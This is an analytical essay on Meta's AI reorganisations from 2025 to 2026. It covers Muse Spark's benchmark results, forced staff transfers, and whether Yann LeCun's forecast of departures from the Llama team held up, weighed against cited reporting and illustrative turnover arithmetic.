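FAIR did not benefit from the reorganisations even though it had not built Llama 4, which suggests they were not only a punishment for the model. It lost its multimedia team to AGI Foundations in May. The same month Fergus, who had founded the lab with LeCun and then spent five years at Google, returned to replace Joelle Pineau as its head. He wrote on LinkedIn that Meta's commitment to long-term research "remains unwavering", O'Brien reports.

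In June FAIR came under Wang with everyone else. In August Wang wrote that FAIR would be "an innovation engine for MSL" and that Meta would try to build many of its ideas into TBD Lab's training runs. According to The American Bazaar, FAIR's researchers had previously been almost as independent as academics and had passed relatively little to the rest of Meta's AI division. LeCun remained chief AI scientist, but Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT from OpenAI, was given the similar title of chief scientist of the new division.

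Zuckerberg made every other AI team at Meta serve one lab, so some of what happened to GenAI was part of a general change. But FAIR kept its name, its own head and research that the lab was not doing, while AGI Foundations kept none of these. The difference suggests that Zuckerberg thought FAIR was doing the wrong kind of work, or too little that was useful to him, and that other people needed to redo GenAI's work.

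### Muse Spark and its successors

TBD Lab's first major model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, a year and three days after Llama 4. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) scores it at 52 on a combined index, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 4 Maverick scored 18 on the same index, eWeek's *Meta Debuts ‘Muse Spark’ AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google* reports. Meta admitted that Muse Spark still had gaps in coding and in long tasks that a model carries out by itself.

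Meta handled the testing of Muse Spark better than it had LMArena. It gave Artificial Analysis early access and let the firm run its own tests. But it kept the weights private, for the first time with a major model, so developers could not download Muse Spark and compare it with the advertised version as they had with Maverick. The Financial Times reported in June that outsiders found the model hard to assess because Meta had mostly used it inside its own products.

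Meta has released new versions quickly since then. Artificial Analysis keeps making its index harder, so scores are comparable only within the same version of the index. The first Muse Spark, for example, did not get worse, but its score fell from 52 in April to 43 on the version in use in August. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* now lists an estimated score of 31.

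| Model | Release (2026) | Index score at the time | Some models ahead of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | 51 (the first Muse Spark: 43) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | 54 | Claude Opus 5 (61), Claude Fable 5 (60), GPT-5.6 Sol (59), Kimi K3 (57) |
| Muse Wonder Full | October | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) |

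The August scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), which put Meta level with SpaceXAI in third place among American labs and found that the new version cost more per task. Part of July's improvement came from the model declining to answer instead of guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Muse Spark 1.1 scored 18 on a test of factual knowledge, up from 4, although it got about as many answers right as before. Its rate of wrong guesses had fallen by 35 points, to 38%.

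By October, Meta's Muse Wonder Full trailed only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, tying with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and beating OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by three points (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*).

*Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta's announcement of that release, dates the start of the company's "ground-up overhaul" to fourteen months earlier, in August 2025, the month Wang dissolved AGI Foundations. The announcement also addresses "benchmaxxing", the practice of tuning a model to do well on popular tests at the expense of everything else, which was one of the main complaints about Llama 4. Meta divided its tests into tasks it had focused on in the later stages of training and tasks it had not, then ran Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort. At a given score on the practised tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the unpractised ones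 than the trend for Muse Spark predicted.

Meta attributes this to the larger model it started from. If so, the newer model's scores are a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar work, though Meta chose the tasks and decided which ones counted as unpractised.

Meta's most recent model, a small one called Muse Ember, came out on 9 November. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) says the model matches the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost, though Muse Ember's cost is partly an estimate.

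### Was the old team the problem?

Muse Spark's results support Zuckerberg's decision to start again. TBD Lab brought Meta back to fourth place in about nine months, from July 2025 to April 2026. GenAI had fallen behind over about the same length of time, between the releases of Llama 3.1 and Llama 4. The rise from 18 points to 52 overstates the difference, since every leading developer's models improved over that year, but Meta did gain in rank.

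The comparison is unfair to GenAI in other ways. Wang's researchers had more computing power per person, much higher pay and, according to the Financial Times, unusual autonomy. They could also learn from another year of other companies' work, and they trained Muse Spark partly with open models from outside Meta, including Chinese ones. GenAI apparently changed the basic design of Llama 4 in January 2025, about three months before its release. The Llama team might or might not have done as well with a year under the same conditions as Wang's.

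Muse Spark also contained some of the old team's work. TBD Lab tried to write an entirely new codebase for training models but ran into difficulties, several people told the Financial Times. It eventually used parts of Meta's existing infrastructure, including code and datasets associated with Llama 4. Wang later suggested that his team had developed the model "from scratch", which irritated people who thought he was ignoring the Llama team's contribution. In October Meta shared credit more widely for Muse Wonder, attributing it to "teams across Meta".

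The reuse of GenAI's code and data suggests that the trouble lay in how Meta ran the project, including its deadlines, late design changes and lack of anyone to settle technical arguments. If GenAI's engineers had simply not been good enough, a new lab would have thrown out their code and data first. Wang seems to have dealt with some of these problems. People familiar with the discussions told the Financial Times that he put improving the models first, while some other leaders cared more about getting AI products out quickly. According to LeCun, pressure from Zuckerberg to release products quickly had made GenAI too cautious.

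Insiders disagreed about how much Wang had achieved. Russ Salakhutdinov, a former vice president of AI research at Meta, called the amount of work TBD Lab did in a short time "very impressive". A former Meta AI employee said that Wang, Zuckerberg and the lab had "set a pretty low bar for Muse Spark internally and externally". Several employees said that staff who were asked to try Muse Spark for programming still preferred Anthropic's Claude. These comments date from June 2026, before the stronger versions came out.

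### The Applied AI unit and Zuckerberg's July remarks

Meta's AI work remained disordered after GenAI was replaced. In March 2026 Zuckerberg created Applied AI, a unit of about 6,500 people, to help make Wang's models competitive. Maher Saba, a 12-year Meta veteran, led it and reported to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’* describes how Meta moved engineers there from its product, infrastructure and security teams, whether or not they wanted to go, and had them label data and rate models' answers. These engineers called themselves draftees, and one told WIRED, "You have zero purpose in life all of a sudden."

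Another employee took over a company-wide livestream to insult an executive. Bosworth told staff that the reorganisation had been "atrocious" and that morale was close to the worst he had seen in 20 years. Zuckerberg admitted in a memo that the changes had "caused distress" and added that "we've made mistakes and will almost certainly make more".

Most of the draftees had probably never worked in GenAI, so their complaints are not evidence of how Zuckerberg treated the Llama team. They do show that he could reorganise thousands of people abruptly and badly for reasons other than a loss of confidence in them. He moved these engineers because he wanted more and better training data. This is a reason to be careful about inferring his opinion of GenAI's staff from how he reorganised them.

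In early July Zuckerberg also acknowledged that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, had progressed more slowly at Meta than he had expected. By then Meta had cut 8,000 jobs and reassigned 7,000 employees to AI teams, according to Clubic's *Après avoir licencié à foison, Zuckerberg reconnaît que le virage vers l’IA* (2026). So fifteen months after Llama 4, he was again disappointed with the pace, even though Meta had a new AI chief and a new lab, and few of GenAI's managers still held leadership roles. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 within a week of that report and Muse Wonder, built largely for agents, in October.

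## Who left, and whether LeCun's forecast held

Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had led GenAI until the May 2025 split, became Airbnb's chief technology officer on 14 January 2026, twelve days after the Financial Times published its interview with LeCun. LeCun had said that many people had already left and, as Small quotes him, that "a lot of people who haven't yet left will leave".

People left both before and after the interview. But reporters have named few who came from GenAI, and it is unclear how many of those left because Zuckerberg had lost confidence in them. In 2026 Meta also cut a tenth of its workforce and forced thousands of engineers into new jobs, so many would have left even if Llama 4 had succeeded.

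### Six people from GenAI or Llama 4

The table lists six people who worked in GenAI or on Llama 4 and have since left Meta. The fourth column comes from the appendix to *The Llama 4 Herd*, an unofficial survey that credits well over a thousand people with work on the models.

| Person | Left Meta | Work at Meta | Credited on Llama 4 | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tijmen Blankevoort | By July 2025 | Research scientist, GenAI | Yes | – |
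| Chaya Nayak | By late August 2025 | Wider MSL, outside TBD Lab | Yes | – |
| Rohan Varma | By late August 2025 | Wider MSL, outside TBD Lab | Yes | – |
| Loredana Crisan | By September 2025 | Vice president of GenAI product design | No | Chief design officer, Figma |
| Ahmad Al-Dahle | By January 2026 | Head of GenAI until May 2025 | No | Chief technology officer, Airbnb |
| Joshua Saxe | February 2026 | AI security, outside GenAI | Yes | His own start-up |

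Blankevoort had resigned by 9 July 2025, when The Information reported on his 2,000-word essay, which was spreading inside the company. "I have yet to meet someone in Meta-GenAI that truly enjoys being there," he wrote, as quoted in *Meta researcher criticizes company’s AI culture in scathing essay* (2025). NDTV's *"Metastatic Cancer"* (2025) calls him a senior figure on the Llama team and quotes another line, "We are in a culture of fear."

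Zuckerberg had announced MSL only nine days before that report, so Blankevoort's unhappiness with GenAI probably predated the new division. He complained about what it was like to work in the group, and someone who left for that reason might well have gone even if Zuckerberg had kept his faith in GenAI. But a frightened and disorganised group is roughly what one would expect if LeCun was right about the pressure on it.

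Field reported the departures of Nayak, Varma and several new recruits in August 2025. Nayak and Varma had both worked on Llama 4, so their departures fit LeCun's claim much better than those of the new recruits.

Crisan's last job at Meta was vice president of GenAI product design, according to Traction's *From Pixels to Data Sets* (2025), so she probably had little to do with how Llama 4 performed or how its scores were reported. She had spent nearly a decade at Meta, where she also led teams on Messenger and Instagram's direct messages, before moving to Figma, which makes design software, according to It's Nice That's *Figma's Loredana Crisan talks taste, last-minute decisions and the art of prioritisation*. Running design for all of Figma was also an attractive job, whatever Zuckerberg thought of GenAI.

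Al-Dahle's move is the best documented. Airbnb published the email in which its chief executive, Brian Chesky, introduced him to staff as the founder of Meta's generative AI group and leader of the team behind Llama. According to Bloomberg's *Airbnb Hires Meta’s Head of Generative AI as New Tech Chief* (2026), he took charge of engineering and data science. The job title in the headline was out of date, because Al-Dahle had been without a team since August. He was still at Airbnb in late November, when Mills (2026), in *How I use AI*, interviewed him about how he uses AI agents. The published interview does not cover why he left Meta.

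Al-Dahle's departure is the strongest evidence for LeCun's forecast. No one in GenAI had lost more in the reorganisations, and he left within five months of losing his team. His new job was bigger than the one he had by then at Meta and would have tempted him anyway, but he might not have been looking if he had still been running GenAI.

Al-Dahle's departure, though, is weaker evidence for LeCun's forecast than it seems. His predecessor at Airbnb, Ari Balogh, stepped aside in December 2025, the month LeCun had lunch with the Financial Times. Companies rarely fill a post like that in a few weeks, so Al-Dahle was probably already talking to Airbnb. LeCun may have heard about those talks and been reporting what he knew rather than predicting.

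Saxe is a more doubtful case. He worked on Llama's security but belonged to Meta's security organisation, and he joined the effort by reading the Llama team's internal posts and messaging people with ideas. He writes in *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)* (Saxe, 2026) that he left by choice, just after a promotion, to start a company. By his account, he always got a "greatly exceeds" performance rating, even in a year when he spent about two months struggling to find a role.

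His essay is more useful for its account of colleagues leaving. He wrote that by May 2026 many of the colleagues he admired had moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft. He doesn't name them or say how many had worked on Llama. But he worked near the Llama team and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, so the six in the table are presumably a small part of the total.

### Departures that do not fit the claim

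In May 2025 several outlets reported that Meta had lost 11 of the 14 researchers credited on the first Llama paper. Johnivan (2025), in *Will Meta’s Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?*, takes the figure from Business Insider. Naman Goyal went to Thinking Machines Lab, Eric Hambro to Anthropic and Aurélien Rodriguez to Cohere. Five others went to Mistral, a Paris start-up founded by former Meta researchers, according to Maginative's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus*. Only Hugo Touvron, Xavier Martinet and Faisal Azhar were still at Meta.

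The eleven exits are weaker support for LeCun than they seem, because they concern a different team and an earlier period. FAIR built the first Llama. CryptoRank dates the exits from January 2023 to early 2025, and if that is right, all eleven people left before Llama 4 came out. Goyal is a partial exception because *The Llama 4 Herd* also credits him with work on Llama 4, but he too seems to have left before Zuckerberg had any reason to be upset about the release.

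Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, doesn't fit either, because she announced her departure on 1 April 2025, four days before Llama 4's release. Associated Press (2025) reported that she would leave at the end of May after eight years at Meta.

Most of the departures that drew attention in August 2025 were of people Meta had just hired. Field reported that Ethan Knight was the only person who had left TBD Lab by then. Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal reportedly never started there. The Decoder reported that Agarwal, who had joined Meta that April, wrote that he "felt the pull to take on a different kind of risk". Zuckerberg had been trying to recruit these people, so he had not lost confidence in them.

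The same is true of Andrew Tulloch, a researcher Meta hired in 2025. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch delayed leaving until the company had launched its Muse models and assistant. His exit became public in September 2026.

The departures of Knight and Tulloch would count toward LeCun's forecast if it had been about Wang's leadership, as Small took it to be, but then arrivals would matter too. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz, a prominent researcher who had rejoined OpenAI earlier in 2026, moved to MSL in August. Meta could still recruit people its competitors wanted more than a year after Wang took over.

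### The job cuts of 2025 and 2026

LeCun said people had "left", which could include people Meta dismissed. On 22 October 2025, Wang told staff that Meta was cutting about 600 jobs in MSL. SiliconANGLE's *Meta lays off 600 AI workers to streamline its Superintelligence Labs unit* (2025) reports that the cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) notes that TBD Lab, which was not cut, included many of the highly paid recent hires.

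Wang explained the cuts by saying that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", as quoted in Fortune (2025). He didn't blame Llama 4. Meta encouraged affected employees to apply for other jobs at the company and kept hiring for TBD Lab, according to the Associated Press' *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025). Some of the 600 may have stayed in other roles.

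Some of these people must have come from GenAI, because Wang had moved its staff into the four MSL teams in August and three of those teams lost jobs. The number from GenAI is not public. FAIR also lost jobs, though it had not built Llama 4, so the cuts did not only target the people responsible for the model. They partly fit LeCun's account, because Meta protected the newcomers and let the older groups shrink.

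Four named departures in 2025 would not by themselves be "a lot" for a group of GenAI's size, but together with the October cuts and the people Saxe mentions, they make LeCun's first statement likely to be true. He would also have seen colleagues leave FAIR, and may not have distinguished between the two groups when he spoke over lunch.

The 2026 cuts were far larger and covered the whole company. On 20 May Meta laid off about 10% of its employees, around 8,000 people. Gergely Orosz reported in *The Pulse* that Meta later withdrew many of the notices it had issued in Britain, where the law requires notice of mass layoffs. By then the recipients had started looking for other jobs.

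Nobody has published how many of the 8,000 people laid off had worked in GenAI. If the cuts had fallen evenly across Meta, about 10% of former GenAI staff would have lost their jobs that day, but Llama 4 would not have been the reason, since the same share of accountants and recruiters would have gone too.

### Other reasons to leave

Rivals were offering Meta's engineers a lot of money. Orosz talked to seven senior engineers who were offered extra shares by Meta after they resigned, something the company had not done before. The grants were worth from $400,000 to more than $1 million over three years, and the largest went to people with offers from Anthropic or OpenAI. Of the three engineers with Anthropic offers, two turned down the shares, and the third accepted them but left for Anthropic a month later and forfeited the grant.

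Pay was evidently not the only attraction. One engineer whom Meta had forced into data labelling left for a job at Google that paid less, even after Google raised its offer on hearing what Meta would pay to keep the engineer. Another started looking for a job a few weeks before the May layoffs, guessing there was a 50% chance of being laid off. This engineer kept the job and turned down two offers after getting a supportive new manager, but left a month later. Orosz's examples come from across the company, so they show why engineers were leaving Meta in 2026, but not that people from GenAI were any more likely to leave.

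He also mentions a less dramatic reason for leaving, which is that employees' pay would drop once their 2023 stock grants ran out. Meta's share price had risen from about $200 in March 2023 to about $540 when he wrote, so shares granted around March 2023 had nearly tripled in value. Meta set up GenAI in February 2023, so the people it hired for the group that spring would face this drop whether or not anyone had sidelined them.

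Resentment of newcomers' pay is harder to separate from Zuckerberg's loss of confidence, because he offered them so much when he did not think his existing staff could catch up. An engineer who left GenAI because a new colleague earned fifty times as much would also be leaving, indirectly, because of that loss of confidence. *Turnover Hits Meta’s New AI Division as Early Hires Exit*, in The National CIO Review, reports that former staff also complained of unclear communication as goals and teams changed.

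Some of the departures may have been normal turnover. When a number of people left Meta's AI teams in early 2024, Erik Meijer, who had recently left himself, told Fortune (2024) that the timing might simply reflect the yearly performance reviews. Llama 3 came out that spring and was a success. If Meijer was right, people tend to leave early in the year, so some departures soon after LeCun's December forecast were likely anyway. Al-Dahle and Saxe both left in the next two months.

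Turnover at Meta was high even for people who did well. Saxe writes that he loved working there but daydreamed about quitting on the morning after almost every share payout. He describes teams banding together to avoid being among the "20% or so" whom Meta would push out that year. This is one former employee's rough estimate, but even at half that rate, a group of 1,000 would lose 100 people in an ordinary year, not counting resignations.

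The authors of the first Llama paper are a useful comparison here. If 3 of 14 remained after about two and a quarter years, the share who stayed each year was

(3/14)^(1/2.25) ≈ 0.50

About half of those still at Meta left each year, while Llama was doing well and Zuckerberg was enthusiastic about it. These 14 were unusually well known and competitors badly wanted them, so most engineers would have left at a much lower rate. Still, the best people behind Llama were leaving in large numbers long before Llama 4's disappointing release.

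Departing staff could also join LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, whose leaders include former Meta staff. LeCun was therefore predicting departures from a company he was about to recruit from. This probably matters more for FAIR than for GenAI, because AMI Labs works on world models rather than the language models GenAI's engineers know how to build. Al-Dahle, Crisan and Saxe all went elsewhere.

### What would test the forecast

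LeCun's forecast was so open-ended that it was very likely to come true. If he meant GenAI, and it had about 1,000 people, losing only 5% of them a year would still mean 50 departures, or about one a week, and 5% would be low for a technology company. The same forecast would have been safe to make about almost any large team at Meta.

A proper test of LeCun's forecast would start with a list of everyone in GenAI on 5 April 2025, the day Llama 4 came out. The contributor list in *The Llama 4 Herd* is the nearest public substitute, but it repeats Ning Li's name more than a hundred times and several others twice. It also omits Al-Dahle and includes Goyal, who had apparently left before the release, and people from outside GenAI, such as Saxe. Someone could correct the list and look up each person's career on LinkedIn, but many product staff would still be missing.

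The next step would be to count resignations separately from dismissals and compare them with those of similar engineers elsewhere at Meta. The comparison is necessary because the layoffs, the forced transfers and the offers from Anthropic affected everyone. To take invented figures, suppose that GenAI's resignation rate was 12% in 2024 and 25% in the year after Llama 4, while the rate for comparable engineers rose from 10% to 18%. The rise peculiar to GenAI would be

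(25 − 12) − (18 − 10) = 5 percentage points

So 8 of the 13 points by which GenAI's rate rose would reflect conditions across the company. The other 5 points would be 50 people in a group of 1,000. Chance alone could move GenAI's yearly rate by 2 or 3 points either way, or somewhat more if friends tend to leave together. A 5-point difference would therefore probably not be due to chance, provided the comparison group was at least as large as GenAI.

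Even this would not show whether people left because Zuckerberg had lost confidence in GenAI or because, as Blankevoort complained, it was an unhappy place to work. Comparing the Llama engineers Wang took into TBD Lab with those he left out could help, since both groups had worked in the same culture. If LeCun was right about why people would go, those left out should have resigned more often. The comparison would be biased against him, because Wang presumably chose the engineers rivals also most wanted to hire. Ideally, it would include only resignations before 20 May 2026, when company-wide layoffs gave everyone at Meta a reason to look for another job.
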